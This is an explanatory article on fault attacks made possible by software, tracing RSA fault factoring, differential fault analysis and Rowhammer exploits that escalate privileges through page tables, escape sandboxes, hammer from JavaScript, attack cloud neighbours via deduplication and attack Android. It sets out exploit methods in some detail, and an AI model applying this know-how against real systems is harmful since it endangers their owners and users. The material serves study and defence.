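# Hardware faults triggered by software, and the end of the physical-access assumption

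## Fault attacks before 2014 and the assumption of physical access

A fault attack deliberately makes a chip compute or store something wrong, then exploits the error to break security. An attacker might disturb the power supply of a bank card while its chip signs a payment, and work out the card's secret key from the faulty signature. Cryptographers have studied such attacks since 1996. For the first eighteen years, they saw them mainly as a problem for smartcards and other devices that an attacker can hold, and less for computers in offices or data centres, where nobody could reach the chips with a laser or a doctored power supply. In 2014, researchers showed that an ordinary program can flip bits in a computer's memory by reading nearby memory very often, an effect called Rowhammer. From 2017, others caused faults through the software controls for a chip's voltage and clock speed. Later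 targets include the graphics processors that run AI models.

A threat model states which attackers and abilities a system should resist, so it determines whether a designer has to consider fault attacks. According to Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for writers of internet standards, a threat model should identify the threats that matter and rule others "explicitly out of scope". An attack or ability ruled out in this way is an exclusion. Every threat model needs exclusions, because an attacker with enough money and patience can break nearly any system. The usual internet threat model, for example, assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network but that the computers at either end have not been compromised.

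Rescorla and Korver also suggested sorting attacks by the capabilities they require. For fault attacks, the most important capability is access. An attack's access requirement is what the attacker must hold or control before starting, such as the device itself, administrator rights or just a network connection. Designers often exclude an attack because its access requirement looks too hard to meet, but that reasoning fails once somebody finds a way to carry out the same attack with less access.

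### How one faulty signature gives away an RSA key

The best-known fault attack is on RSA, a widely used method of signing messages. The signer picks two large prime numbers, p and q, publishes their product N together with a number e, and keeps p, q and a further number d secret. To sign a message, represented as a number m, the signer computes s = m^d mod N, the remainder when m^d is divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by computing s^e mod N, which should equal m. Anyone who factors N into p and q can work out d, so RSA is secure only if N is hard to factor.

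Raising a number to the power d is slow, so most implementations compute the signature once modulo p and once modulo q. They then combine the results with the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the one number below N with the right remainder for both primes. Each of the two computations takes about an eighth as long as the full one, so signing is about four times as fast.

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997), in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*, found that computing an RSA signature separately modulo each prime factor of N is dangerous on hardware that makes errors. If an error affects only one of the two computations, the resulting signature is correct modulo one prime and wrong modulo the other, which is enough to factor N.

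For example, suppose p = 11 and q = 13, so N = 143, with e = 7 and d = 103. The message is 2, and a fault changes the half of the signature computed modulo 13 from 11 to 10.

| | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Half modulo 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Half modulo 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Joined signature s | 63 | 140 |
| Check: s^7 mod 143 | 2 | 101 |

The attacker sees the signature 140 and knows the message and the public numbers 143 and 7. Subtracting the message from the result of the failed check gives 101 − 2 = 99. This is a multiple of 11 because the half modulo 11 was correct, but not of 13 because the other half was wrong. The greatest common divisor of 99 and 143 is therefore 11, which is one of the secret primes, and 143 / 11 gives the other. The attacker can then compute d the same way the signer did. Real values of N have hundreds of digits, but finding a greatest common divisor is quick even at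 that size, while factoring N directly is not.

The original attack compared a correct and a faulty signature on the same message. In the example, gcd(140 − 63, 143) is again 11. The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra then noticed that the faulty signature alone is enough if the attacker knows the message. The attack works with any kind of error, however many bits it changes, as long as the error stays within one half. Kaliski and Robshaw (1997), in *Comments on Some New Attacks on Cryptographic Devices*, a bulletin from the research arm of the company that sold RSA, added that longer keys do not make the attack any harder.

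Attacks on other schemes need more faults. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), an expanded version of their earlier paper, estimates that an attacker needs about 1,000 faulty signatures to recover the key from RSA without the shortcut. For Fiat–Shamir and Schnorr, two schemes that prove a person's identity, it estimates about 10 and 10,000 faulty runs respectively.

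The defence is simple, at least for RSA. The device checks its own signature and releases it only if the check passes. Kaliski and Robshaw pointed out that this adds little computation, since the public exponent e is normally small and checking is much faster than signing.

### Differential fault analysis

Soon after the RSA result, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir extended the idea to ciphers that encrypt and decrypt with the same secret key. Their main target was DES, the standard cipher of the time, which scrambles a block of data in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half the block with some bits of the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables.

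In differential fault analysis, the attacker has the device encrypt the same input twice, once normally and once with a fault near the end, so that the error changes only a few bits of the output instead of spreading across all of it. The attacker compares the two outputs to work out which of the cipher's tables received a changed input and how their results differed, then rules out any values of the key bits feeding those tables that could not have produced these changes. Repeating this with more faulty encryptions leaves little of the key unknown. Biham and Shamir needed about 200 faulty outputs and confirmed the method in a software simulation.

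*Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) objected that nobody had shown how to produce the simulated faults in practice. On many smartcards the key shares its memory with several kilobytes of program code, so a random one-bit error that had any effect would more likely crash the card than yield a useful wrong answer. The paper proposed corrupting instructions instead of data. If the attacker can make the processor skip a step that mixes in part of the key, each faulty output reveals about five bits. Six such outputs reveal about 30 of the key's 56 bits, leaving few enough possible keys to try one by one. Corrupting the instruction that counts the rounds is more effective still, because DES gives almost no protection if it stops after one or two rounds. The paper estimated that breaking DES by corrupting instructions would take between one and ten faulty outputs.

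### What it took to cause a fault

Amateurs were already using fault attacks on pay-television cards. A smartcard draws its power and its clock signal from the reader, so whoever builds the reader controls both. The hackers replaced a single tick of the card's 5 MHz clock with one or more ticks at 20 MHz. Signals take different times to cross a chip, so only some arrive before such a short tick ends, and the processor carries out the wrong instruction. A glitch during the loop that sends the card's reply could stop the card from counting the bytes it still had to send, so that it sent out its whole memory. A brief disturbance of the supply voltage has similar effects. According to Anderson and Kuhn, someone working at home could obtain the hardware for these attacks.

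Glitches suit the RSA attack especially well because the card spends most of its signing time on the two halves of the computation, and nearly any disturbance is enough. Anderson and Kuhn imagined a criminal's shop terminal that glitches the customer's card, factors N, computes the correct signature and passes it to the bank without the customer or the bank noticing.

Changing a chip's contents directly took more equipment. After removing the packaging, an attacker could overwrite single bits of permanent memory with a laser cutter mounted on a microscope, or set them with two fine needles. The tools cost a few thousand dollars at most, and undergraduates could use them unsupervised in many universities. In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002), Skorobogatov and Anderson taped a $30 second-hand camera flash to a probing station, a microscope bench for testing chips, and narrowed the beam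 with a hole in aluminium foil. This let them set or clear any chosen bit in the working memory of a common microcontroller. The attacker still had to remove the chip's packaging but no longer needed to touch the circuits.

Researchers proposed radiation more often than they used it. Biham and Shamir's model assumed a low dose of ionising radiation, and researchers had long known from satellites and nuclear testing that radiation disrupts electronics. Heat was easier to use. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) produced errors in an ordinary PC by heating its memory to 100°C.

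These attacks once needed a semiconductor laboratory worth millions of dollars, but within a few years a home-made circuit or a used flashgun was enough. They all still required the target to be within arm's reach, or at least plugged into something the attacker had built.

### Why ordinary computers could leave faults out

Makers of smartcards had to take fault attacks seriously, because the person holding the card may well be the attacker. By 1997 many devices contained sensors for abnormal voltage or clock speed, and the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware also covered such tampering. For most other machines, people assumed that an attacker would not have physical access, and so saw little need to defend against fault attacks. Some of the clearest statements of this reasoning come from people who understood the attacks well.

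Kaliski and Robshaw called the RSA attack "one form of physical attack" and left the question of its practicality largely to physicists and hardware designers. Boneh and colleagues distinguished more carefully between latent faults (permanent bugs in a chip or program), transient faults (random glitches) and induced faults, and tied only induced faults to physical access. A web server or certificate authority might leak its key through a chance error with no attacker nearby, though an attacker relying on such an error would have to wait for it. They judged that the sensors in most smartcards probably made deliberately causing faults cost more than an attacker could gain.

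ARM, whose processor designs are used in most mobile phones, built a similar judgement into TrustZone, its technology for isolating a secure part of a chip. Its white paper on TrustZone (ARM, 2009) sorted attacks into three classes. In a "hack attack" the attacker can only run software. A "shack attack" uses cheap electronics from a hobby shop, and a "lab attack" uses laboratory equipment, including lasers to glitch a running circuit. ARM put lab attacks outside TrustZone's scope and advised designers in most cases to limit the damage from them rather than try to prevent them, for instance by giving each device its own secrets. The advice is sensible for attacks that need a laboratory, but the scheme has no class for an attacker who glitches the circuit using only software.

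The Princeton experiment came closest to an attack that needed no physical access. Govindavajhala and Appel attacked Java, a system that runs untrusted programs safely by checking in advance that they never confuse one type of data with another. Their program filled memory with many millions of copies of a single address. If a bit flipped in one of the copies, the altered address would very probably lead to data of the wrong type, which the program could use to write anywhere in the Java system's memory. About 70% of single-bit errors in the program's own data were enough for it to take over. When the researchers flipped random bits anywhere in the machine's memory, the program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials. The program needed no special privileges, but it could not cause the flip itself. An attacker without access to the machine would have to "wait for a cosmic ray" to flip a bit.

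Many readers probably dismissed the attack because it required physical access. When the user gillus posted the paper on the technology forum Slashdot and mentioned the researchers' 50-watt spotlight, a highly rated reply joked that "it's easy to compromise a machine to which you have physical access". One forum joke is weak evidence of what the profession thought, but later researchers describe the period similarly. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Plundervolt* that fault attacks long seemed of limited importance because they required physical access to the device. Security designs for ordinary computers often excluded faults implicitly. Gruss, Maurice and Mangard (2015) wrote in *Rowhammer.js* that a fundamental assumption of software security is that only a program with permission to write to a memory location can change it. A designer who assumes this has ruled out memory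 faults, even if the design never mentions them.

### Five access requirements, and the word "remote"

The attacks known by 2026 fall under five access requirements, from the most demanding to the least:

1. The device in hand. The attacker can open it, heat it, or control its power and clock.
2. Privileged software. The attacker runs code with administrator or operating-system rights but need not be near the machine.
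3. An unprivileged program. The attacker runs ordinary code without special rights. A customer who rents a virtual machine on a shared server belongs here too, since being administrator of the rented part gives no rights over the server.
4. A web page that the victim visits. The attacker's code runs inside the browser, which denies it access to files and to memory addresses.
5. Network traffic only. None of the attacker's code runs on the machine at all.

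The order reflects how much the attacker must control beforehand, and is a poor guide to how difficult the attack is. Attacks by privileged software became a serious concern once chip makers began to sell enclaves, protected areas of a processor that should keep their contents safe even from the administrator. Without enclaves, defending against privileged software may seem odd, since an administrator can normally read everything on a machine. Murdock and colleagues noted that early work on faults caused by software looked only at unprivileged attackers, and that enclaves changed this.

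Authors use "remote" for several of these access requirements. ARM's "remote attacker" spreads malicious software and never touches the device, which covers the third requirement and, since ARM included code that runs in a browser, the fourth. Gruss and colleagues call an attack remote when it comes through a web page. Murdock and colleagues used "remotely executing code" to describe Rowhammer, whose first attacks needed a program running on the victim's machine. None of these is an attack by network traffic alone, which a newcomer may well take "remote" to mean. A defender therefore learns little from a claim that an attack is remote until the access requirement is clear.

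### Memory rows, caches and page tables

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows and the rows in banks, with typically 16,000 to 131,000 rows per bank. To read even one byte, the chip must activate the entire row. It drains the row's charges into a row buffer, where data is read and written, and then restores them to the cells. Each bank has only one row buffer, so alternating between two rows of the same bank activates a row at every switch. Charge also leaks from the cells on its own, so the DDR3 and DDR4 standards require the memory to refresh every row, by reading and recharging it, at least once every 64 milliseconds.

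DRAM is slow compared with the processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. If a program reads the same address a million times, normally only the first read reaches DRAM, and the cache supplies the rest. Another read will reach DRAM only after the data has been pushed out of the cache, which is called cache eviction.

The operating system divides physical memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and keeps page tables for each program that record which physical page lies behind each address the program uses. A program can reach only the pages that its tables list, and it cannot edit the tables. This keeps programs separate from one another and from the operating system. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), who turned Rowhammer into working attacks, explained that a program that can write to one of its own page tables can point an entry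 at any page, and so read and change everything in the machine's memory. The tables are stored in DRAM like other data, so their bits can flip too. If an entry holds page number 6, which is 110 in binary, and the last bit flips, the program now reaches page 7, whatever that page contains.

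## 2014 to 2015: Rowhammer lets ordinary programs flip bits in memory

To open a DRAM row, the chip raises the voltage on the wordline, a wire that runs along the row and connects its cells to the row buffer. To close the row, it lowers the voltage. Each change slightly disturbs the rows on either side, making some of their cells leak charge faster than usual. Opening a row once does no harm, but if a program opens it a few hundred thousand times within a few hundredths of a second, a nearby cell may lose so much charge that its bit flips. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) gave the first detailed public account of this effect in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*.

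### Why the neighbouring cells lose charge

The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, did not examine the chips' internal structure and could only suggest causes. The changing voltage on one wordline might briefly raise the voltage on the next and partly open its cells. Charge might also leak through unintended connections between neighbouring parts, or long use might have damaged the cells. At least one large manufacturer confirmed that these were possible causes.

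According to later simulations in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), tiny defects near a wordline trap electrons while its row is open and release them when it closes. Some of these electrons drift into a neighbouring cell and cancel part of its charge, which turns a 1 into a 0. The wordline on the cell's other side pulls electrons out of the cell while its row is open, and not all of them return, so a 0 can become a 1. Earlier simulations of hammering on both sides at once had predicted only flips from 1 to 0, although real chips show flips in both directions.

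Denser chips made the problem worse for three reasons. A smaller cell holds less charge, so less leakage can change its value. Cells closer together also disturb each other more, and small variations in manufacturing leave more cells unusually sensitive. Engineers had known about such disturbance since the first commercial DRAM chip, the Intel 1103, and relied on better insulation and factory tests to contain it. One of these tests, the "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times, far too few to reveal Rowhammer.

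A bit flips only if enough disturbance builds up before the next refresh, which restores the cell's full charge. In the 2014 tests, Kim and colleagues could open a row about 1.14 million times in the usual 64 milliseconds between refreshes. The most sensitive of the three modules they studied closely first flipped a bit after 139,000 openings, about an eighth of that number. The errors disappeared when they refreshed the memory every 8.2 milliseconds. The hammered row itself is safe, because opening a row also recharges it.

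### Testing 129 memory modules

Kim and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers at 50°C, using programmable circuit boards that controlled every memory command. The boards filled alternate rows with 0s and 1s, then opened and closed each row about 2.3 million times, once every 55 nanoseconds for two full refresh periods. They then checked the whole module for changed bits and repeated the test with the 0s and 1s swapped.

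Bits flipped in 110 of the 129 modules, the 85% cited in later papers, including one by Gruss and colleagues. That percentage depends partly on how many old modules were in the sample, so the manufacturing dates are more informative. Most of the 19 modules without errors were among the oldest from their manufacturer, while every module made in 2012 or 2013 was vulnerable. In the worst modules, about one cell in 1,700 could flip.

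Raising the temperature from 50°C to 70°C changed the number of errors by about 10% at most, so this was a different kind of fault from the ones Govindavajhala and Appel had produced with a lamp. The flips were also surprisingly consistent. When the researchers ran the test ten times on three modules, about three quarters of the cells that ever failed did so in all ten runs.

They then caused the same errors on ordinary Intel and AMD computers. Their program repeatedly reads two addresses in different rows of the same bank and removes both from the cache with CLFLUSH, an instruction that any program on these processors may execute. On one Intel processor, more than 11,000 bits flipped in a 2-gigabyte module. The AMD processor, which accessed memory about half as fast, produced at most 47 flips. As a control, the researchers ran a version that reads only one address. This version leaves the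 row open in the row buffer, and it flipped no bits.

None of the program's instructions requires special rights. However, the researchers ran it inside a modified memory tester, which let them choose physical addresses that an operating system normally hides from ordinary programs. Turning the effect into an attack therefore required more work, which they left to others, but they warned that a malicious program might corrupt other programs' data, crash the machine or even take control of it.

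### The proposed defences

The 2014 paper considered seven defences. Manufacturers could design better chips, but the problem might return with the next generation. They or their customers could find the vulnerable cells and stop using them, but a thorough search could take days, and in one module every row contained such cells. Refreshing all rows every 8.2 milliseconds would take up 11% to 35% of the memory's time, compared with 1.4% to 4.5% at the normal rate. Error correction could not repair every error, and counting how often each row opens seemed too expensive.

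Kim and colleagues preferred a method they called PARA, which needs no counters. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. An ordinary program rarely triggers these extra refreshes, but a program that opens the same row many times will almost certainly do so. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no extra refresh during N openings is

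(1 − p/2)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this is about 2 × 10⁻²². If an attacker hammered continuously for a year, the chance of a flip would be about 1 in 10 trillion. In simulations with p five times as high, programs ran 0.2% slower on average.

The method has two weaknesses. The controller must know which rows are physically next to each other, which manufacturers did not publish. The right value of p also depends on how many openings it takes to flip a bit, and this number has fallen sharply. *PRACtical* (2025) gives a figure as low as 4,800 for LPDDR4, a later type of mobile memory. With p still at 0.001, a neighbour would have about a 9% chance of getting no extra refresh during 4,800 openings, so the controller would have to refresh neighbours far more often.

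### From a reliability problem to a security problem

The industry had known about Rowhammer since at least 2012, when Intel filed several patent applications on it. Research outside the industry started slowly. Mutlu recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that a conference rejected his group's paper in 2013, and that two of six reviewers still opposed it when another conference accepted it the following year.

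Seaborn and Dullien, who published their attacks through Google's security research team Project Zero, found no other public material on Rowhammer that discussed security. They suspected that manufacturers saw it purely as a reliability problem. One possible reason, suggested by the abstract of their August 2015 talk, listed in InfoconDB's *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), is that people thought nobody could exploit the flips in practice because hammering a row produces them only with some probability.

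According to the slides of their talk, *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*, Seaborn and Dullien read the paper on 5 September 2014 and had flipped bits on a spare laptop four days later, again with a memory tester. On 18 September they realised that a program did not need to know physical addresses. It could pick pairs of addresses at random, and on a machine with eight banks about one pair in eight would fall in the same bank. This method worked from an ordinary program under Linux. By 7 October they had their first working exploit.

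Seaborn and Dullien also tested 29 laptops and saw bit flips on 15. A few desktop machines showed none, perhaps because their error-correcting memory hid the errors. They cautioned that the sample was too small to be representative and that a laptop without flips in their test might still be vulnerable. On many machines, they got flips in a reasonable time only by hammering the rows on both sides of the target, which they called double-sided hammering.

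### Taking control through a page table

The more powerful of the two exploits runs as an ordinary Linux program and gains control of all the machine's memory. It hammers a large block of its own memory until a bit flips, then checks the bit's position within its 64-bit word. Page-table entries are also 64 bits long, so the position shows which part of an entry the flip would change. On a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, 20 of the 64 bits (31%) identify the physical page, and a flip in any of them is useful. If a flip in a higher bit would produce a page number beyond the end of memory, the program looks for another cell.

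Next, the program has to get a page table into the vulnerable page of memory. It returns that page to the operating system and then maps the same file into its address space thousands of times. The operating system needs a new page table for each mapping, so page tables soon fill most of the memory, very probably including the returned page. On the researchers' test machine, filling 3 gigabytes this way took about three seconds.

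The program now hammers the same rows again. If the bit flips, one entry points to a different page, and since page tables occupy most of the memory, that page is probably another of the program's own tables. The program finds the changed entry by checking which of its addresses no longer lead to the file. It can then edit a page table through that address, and so read or write any page in the machine. Seaborn and Dullien used this to alter a standard system tool that runs with administrator rights to run their code instead.

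The operating system tended to store the file in neighbouring pages, so a flip in a low bit of the page number would only lead to another part of the same file, which the program could already access. The exploit therefore first scatters its pages across memory. The researchers tested it on a machine with little else running and thought a busy one might need more work.

### Escaping from Native Client

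The first exploit they finished attacked Native Client, a part of Google's Chrome browser that Seaborn worked on. Native Client ran machine code from untrusted developers in a sandbox, which was meant to keep a program from affecting the rest of the computer. Before running a program, it checked that the code contained only permitted instructions. As with the Java system that the Princeton researchers had attacked, this check gave no protection if the memory changed afterwards.

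On Intel and AMD processors, instructions vary in length, and the bytes of a harmless instruction can contain a forbidden one. The processor executes the forbidden instruction if the program jumps into the middle of the harmless one. To prevent this, Native Client required programs to round the destination of every computed jump down to a multiple of 32 bytes, and made sure that an instruction started at every such multiple.

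The exploit filled about 250 megabytes with copies of the short code sequence that does the rounding and the jump, then hammered them. A single flip could make the jump take its destination from a different register, one of the processor's small storage slots, whose value had not been rounded. The program could then jump to a hidden instruction and call the operating system directly. Only 13% of possible flips were useful, but Native Client let programs read their own code, so the exploit could check each flip before using it and keep hammering if it didn't help.

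### Why a repeatable flip is worth more than a random one

The Princeton attack could use a much higher share of bit errors than either Rowhammer exploit, but an attacker without physical access to the machine had to wait for an error to occur. Govindavajhala and Appel expected this to take several months on a desktop computer. The attacker could not choose which bit would flip, and a flip in the wrong place might crash the machine.

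With Rowhammer, an attacker can find a useful bit flip before using it in an attack. The program can first look for flips in its own memory, where they do little harm, and discard the useless ones. It then arranges for valuable data to occupy the chosen cell and causes the same flip again. If the attempt fails, it can try again, and it can save the location for a later run. The attacker therefore needs only one suitable cell, even though most flips are useless.

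The number of openings needed to flip a bit is less predictable than the flip's location. *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) measured hundreds of thousands of rows in 212 newer DDR4 chips a thousand times each. The smallest number of openings that caused a flip in any tested row varied by at least 21% over time. This is mainly a problem for defenders, who have to decide how many openings are safe, because an attacker can often just hammer for longer.

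### The ban on the cache-flush instruction

Attackers could now cause faults in ordinary computers by running an unprivileged program, without equipment, administrator rights or physical access. The computer still had to have vulnerable memory, and the program had to be native code, meaning instructions written for that computer's particular processor. Both exploits also used the CLFLUSH instruction, which JavaScript in an ordinary web page cannot call.

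Native Client nearly removed even this barrier. Seaborn and Dullien noted that an app from the Chrome Web Store might have combined the two exploits to escape the sandbox and then take over the machine, though they knew of no app that had done so. A separate version of Native Client for the open web was better protected because it translated programs into machine code itself.

Google responded by banning the CLFLUSH instruction from Native Client, which had previously allowed it as "safe in principle". MITRE's entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, *CVE-2015-0565*, describes the problem as Native Client allowing the instruction, although the fault was in the memory chips. The ban stopped the sandbox exploit as written but not the attack on page tables, because an operating system cannot block ordinary programs from using CLFLUSH.

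The ban could protect Native Client only if hammering depended on CLFLUSH, and Seaborn and Dullien doubted that it did. They suggested that ordinary reads in the right pattern might push data out of the cache fast enough, perhaps even from JavaScript on a web page. Gruss and colleagues soon showed that this was possible.

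## 2015 to 2025: Bit flips from web pages, phone apps and neighbouring virtual machines

A web page can run small JavaScript programs on a visitor's computer. Browsers restrict these programs tightly because they come from strangers. A script cannot call the CLFLUSH instruction. It also has no access to memory addresses, so it cannot determine which of its data lie in neighbouring rows. In July 2015, four months after Seaborn and Dullien published their exploits, Gruss and colleagues released a draft paper showing how to get round both restrictions.

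### Emptying the cache without a flush instruction

The cache is divided into many small sets, and each memory address can occupy only one of them. A set in the largest cache of an Intel processor typically holds 12 or 16 entries, so a program can push its target out by reading enough other addresses that belong to the same set. On older processors, reading each of these addresses once was enough, because the cache discarded the entry that had gone unused the longest. Newer Intel processors follow undocumented rules for choosing what to discard, and can switch between those rules while running.

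A Rowhammer attack must evict data from the cache reliably, so that every read opens the DRAM row, and quickly enough for the repeated reads to flip a bit before the next refresh.

Gruss and colleagues described each reading pattern by four numbers: how many addresses it uses in total, how many it reads in each step, how often it repeats them, and how far it moves along before the next step. They tested 18,293 patterns with 80 million evictions each, which took more than six days. On their machine with a Haswell processor, an Intel design from 2013, 81% of the bit flips came from patterns that evicted the target at least 99.75% of the time. Four of the methods they measured on that machine show how much the pattern matters:

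| Method | Reads per eviction | Time per eviction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush instruction | none | 60 ns | 99.9999% |
| 17 addresses in overlapping pairs | 68 | 180 ns | 99.98% |
| 17 addresses, once each | 17 | 307 ns | 74.5% |
| 20 addresses, once each | 20 | 934 ns | 99.8% |

The pattern with overlapping pairs reads addresses 1 and 2 twice, then 2 and 3 twice, then 3 and 4, and so on. It makes four times as many reads as a single pass through the same 17 addresses but takes little more than half the time. The repeated reads keep the attacker's own addresses in the cache, so the processor rarely has to fetch them from slow DRAM.

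At 180 nanoseconds per eviction, a program can open rows about 350,000 times in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes, compared with fewer than 70,000 times at 934 nanoseconds. The slower pattern would have failed on the most sensitive of the three modules that Kim and colleagues studied closely, which needed 139,000 openings to flip a bit. But one of the laptops in the 2015 tests flipped bits when each row was opened only about 21,500 times per refresh period.

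An attacker does not know in advance which processor a visitor to a web page has, so the script first tries the best patterns from known machines, which takes a few seconds. If none works, the script can search for a new one by adding and removing reads at random. This can take more than 40 minutes, but the script can then reuse the result.

### Finding neighbouring rows through 2 MB pages

When a program reads an address, the processor looks up the matching physical page but leaves the position within the page unchanged. A script can therefore use a position within an ordinary 4-kilobyte page to work out only the lowest 12 bits of the physical address, which is not enough to find a neighbouring row, because rows on the test machines were 128 kilobytes apart.

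Linux uses large, 2-megabyte pages where it can, because they make address lookups faster. Gruss and colleagues noticed that Firefox and Chrome on Linux stored large JavaScript arrays on such pages. Within one of these pages, which covers 16 consecutive row positions, a script can determine the lowest 21 bits of each physical address. Even without finding where the page lies in memory, the script can pick two rows with a third between them and hammer the third from both sides.

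The script finds where each page begins by timing writes to successive parts of a new array. The operating system supplies a page only when the program first touches it, so a short delay marks the start of each page. Browser makers had recently made JavaScript's clock less precise because of other attacks, but these delays were still long enough to detect.

### Which machines the web page could attack

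The results were less uniform than the abstract's reference to attacks on "off-the-shelf systems" suggests. Using eviction in native code, Gruss and colleagues flipped bits on three machines at default settings, including one with newer DDR4 memory. This made it possible again to escape from Native Client, because Google's ban on CLFLUSH no longer prevented the attack.

The researchers could not reproducibly flip bits on the Haswell machine at default settings, even with the flush instruction. They had to make its refresh interval about three times as long, a setting some gamers use to gain speed, and slightly longer than that for JavaScript. They reported flips from JavaScript at default settings on a laptop with an Ivy Bridge processor, the generation before Haswell. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot change the refresh interval, so the laptop result is better evidence that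 the attack was practical.

The attack takes over the machine with an adapted version of Seaborn and Dullien's page-table exploit. The script finds a useful flip just beyond the edge of one of its 2-megabyte pages and releases the memory there. It then allocates many 1-megabyte arrays and touches only one 4-kilobyte page in each, which makes the operating system create many new page tables. One page table serves two such arrays, so about a third of the newly used memory consists of page tables. The chance that a group of page tables lands on the weak cell is therefore about a third, and so is the chance that the altered entry then leads to another of the attacker's tables. Both happen in roughly one attempt in nine, but the script can try again. Unlike the earlier exploit, it does not have to fill nearly all of the memory.

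This exploit worked in Firefox but not in Chrome, which accessed every page of a new array immediately. Each page table in Chrome therefore came with 512 pages of ordinary data, so page tables made up only about 0.2% of the memory. Chrome's behaviour was not a security measure and did not prevent the bit flips themselves.

Three years later, *Grand Pwning Unit* (Frigo, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2018) compared browser attacks and found no published time for a complete attack by this method. It also said that all earlier JavaScript attacks on PCs had needed non-default settings, which in this case meant huge pages. But according to the same paper, Linux turns huge pages on by default on ordinary PC processors, so the criticism about settings fits the Haswell result better than the laptop one. It also fits *Dedup Est Machina*, a 2016 attack on Microsoft's Edge browser that took about 14 minutes.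 Windows did not give Edge huge pages, so the script could not hammer from both sides, and the researchers saw flips only after lowering the refresh rate.

### Reaching a neighbour's memory in the cloud

Cloud providers run different customers' virtual machines on the same server. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, and the software that manages them gives each one its own physical memory. A customer can hammer the memory they are given, but the resulting flips will mostly damage their own data. To attack a neighbour, the customer must first get the neighbour's data into a vulnerable cell.

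In *Flip Feng Shui*, Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016) used memory deduplication to attack a neighbouring virtual machine. Deduplication saves memory when two virtual machines hold pages with identical contents. The server keeps one physical copy for both machines and frees the other. If either machine writes to the shared page, the server first gives it a separate copy, so that the other machine's data does not change.

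The attacker finds a vulnerable cell, then fills the page containing it with an exact copy of a page the victim is known to have. After the server merges the two, the victim's data lies in the attacker's physical page. The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows. Because a bit flip is not a write, the server makes no separate copy, and the victim reads the altered data.

The attacker has to know the whole contents of the target page and cannot freely choose which bit to change. Razavi and colleagues therefore looked for public data in which one wrong bit would be enough for an attack, and chose RSA public keys. Many servers store users' public keys and let a user log in by signing a message with the matching private key. Public keys are not secret, and the code-hosting site GitHub publishes those of its users. The attacker can also make the server load the key file at the right moment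 by trying to log in.

Changing one bit of N produces a number that is almost certainly not the product of two large primes. In the earlier example, N was 143, or 11 × 13. If the bit worth 8 flips from 1 to 0, the server stores 135, which is 3 × 3 × 3 × 5. The attacker can use these factors to compute a matching private exponent, in this case 31, without learning the original private key. The server will then accept signatures made with that exponent.

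With real keys, some altered numbers are still too hard to factor. For the usual 2048-bit keys, a random flip gave a number that the researchers could factor within an hour in about 11% of cases. An attacker who can choose among 48 possible flips therefore has a chance of

1 − 0.89^48 ≈ 99.6%

of finding at least one that works, assuming that they are independent. In the researchers' tests the figure was 99%. The attacker can do this calculation in advance and cause only a flip that is known to be useful.

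Razavi and colleagues ran the login attack 300 times with new keys and new virtual machines. It succeeded on the first attempt in 252 runs (84%), with a median time of 5.3 minutes. In 29 runs the key did not change, and in 19 it changed in an unintended way. Their test machine had the same processor and mainboard models as the Haswell machine that had resisted Gruss and colleagues' attack at default settings. Yet almost every bit position within a page was vulnerable somewhere in the test machine's memory, presumably because its memory module was different.

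A second attack targeted software updates on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. One flip changed the address of the update server from ubuntu.com to ubunvu.com, which the researchers had registered. Another altered the key that Ubuntu uses to check updates, so that the victim installed a malicious package without warning. The altered key no longer matched its own signature, but GnuPG, the program that checked it, ignored the signature. The whole attack took under ten minutes.

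According to Razavi and colleagues, existing cryptographic software was unprepared for such attacks because "bit flipping is not part of their threat model". Most of the researchers worked at VUSec, the security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. VUSec's *Flip Feng Shui* page reports that GnuPG's developers strengthened its signature checks and that a domain registrar permanently blocked the look-alike addresses. VUSec advised cloud providers to turn off deduplication, which increases memory use. In a sample of 1,011 virtual machine images, full deduplication reduced the memory required from 506 to 108 gigabytes.

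The demonstrations ran on a local test machine, so they do not show how many cloud customers were at risk. Razavi and colleagues called deduplication common practice in public clouds, but *Drammer* (van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2016) notes that Amazon's EC2, one of the most popular clouds, did not offer it.

### Taking over a phone from an app without permissions

*Drammer* describes an attack on Android phones that needs neither deduplication nor luck in placing page tables. Researchers had doubted that Rowhammer would work on phones, because the memory controllers in ARM processors might be too slow. Van der Veen and colleagues first tested whether it would work using operating-system rights on a Nexus 5, and saw up to 150 bit flips per minute. Flips became unlikely once each read took 300 nanoseconds or more.

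An ordinary Android app had none of the usual tools for flipping bits. On 32-bit ARM processors, only the operating system can flush the cache, and eviction was too slow. Android had stopped letting apps see the physical addresses of their memory in November 2015, and it did not normally use huge pages. Even filling memory with page tables was risky, because Android closes apps when memory runs short.

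The solution was a feature meant for cameras, displays and other components that access memory directly. These components bypass the processor's cache, and most need their data in one continuous stretch of physical memory. Any app could get uncached, continuous memory from ION, Android's memory manager, without a permission. Every read the app made to this memory therefore reached DRAM, and the app could identify which of its rows were neighbours.

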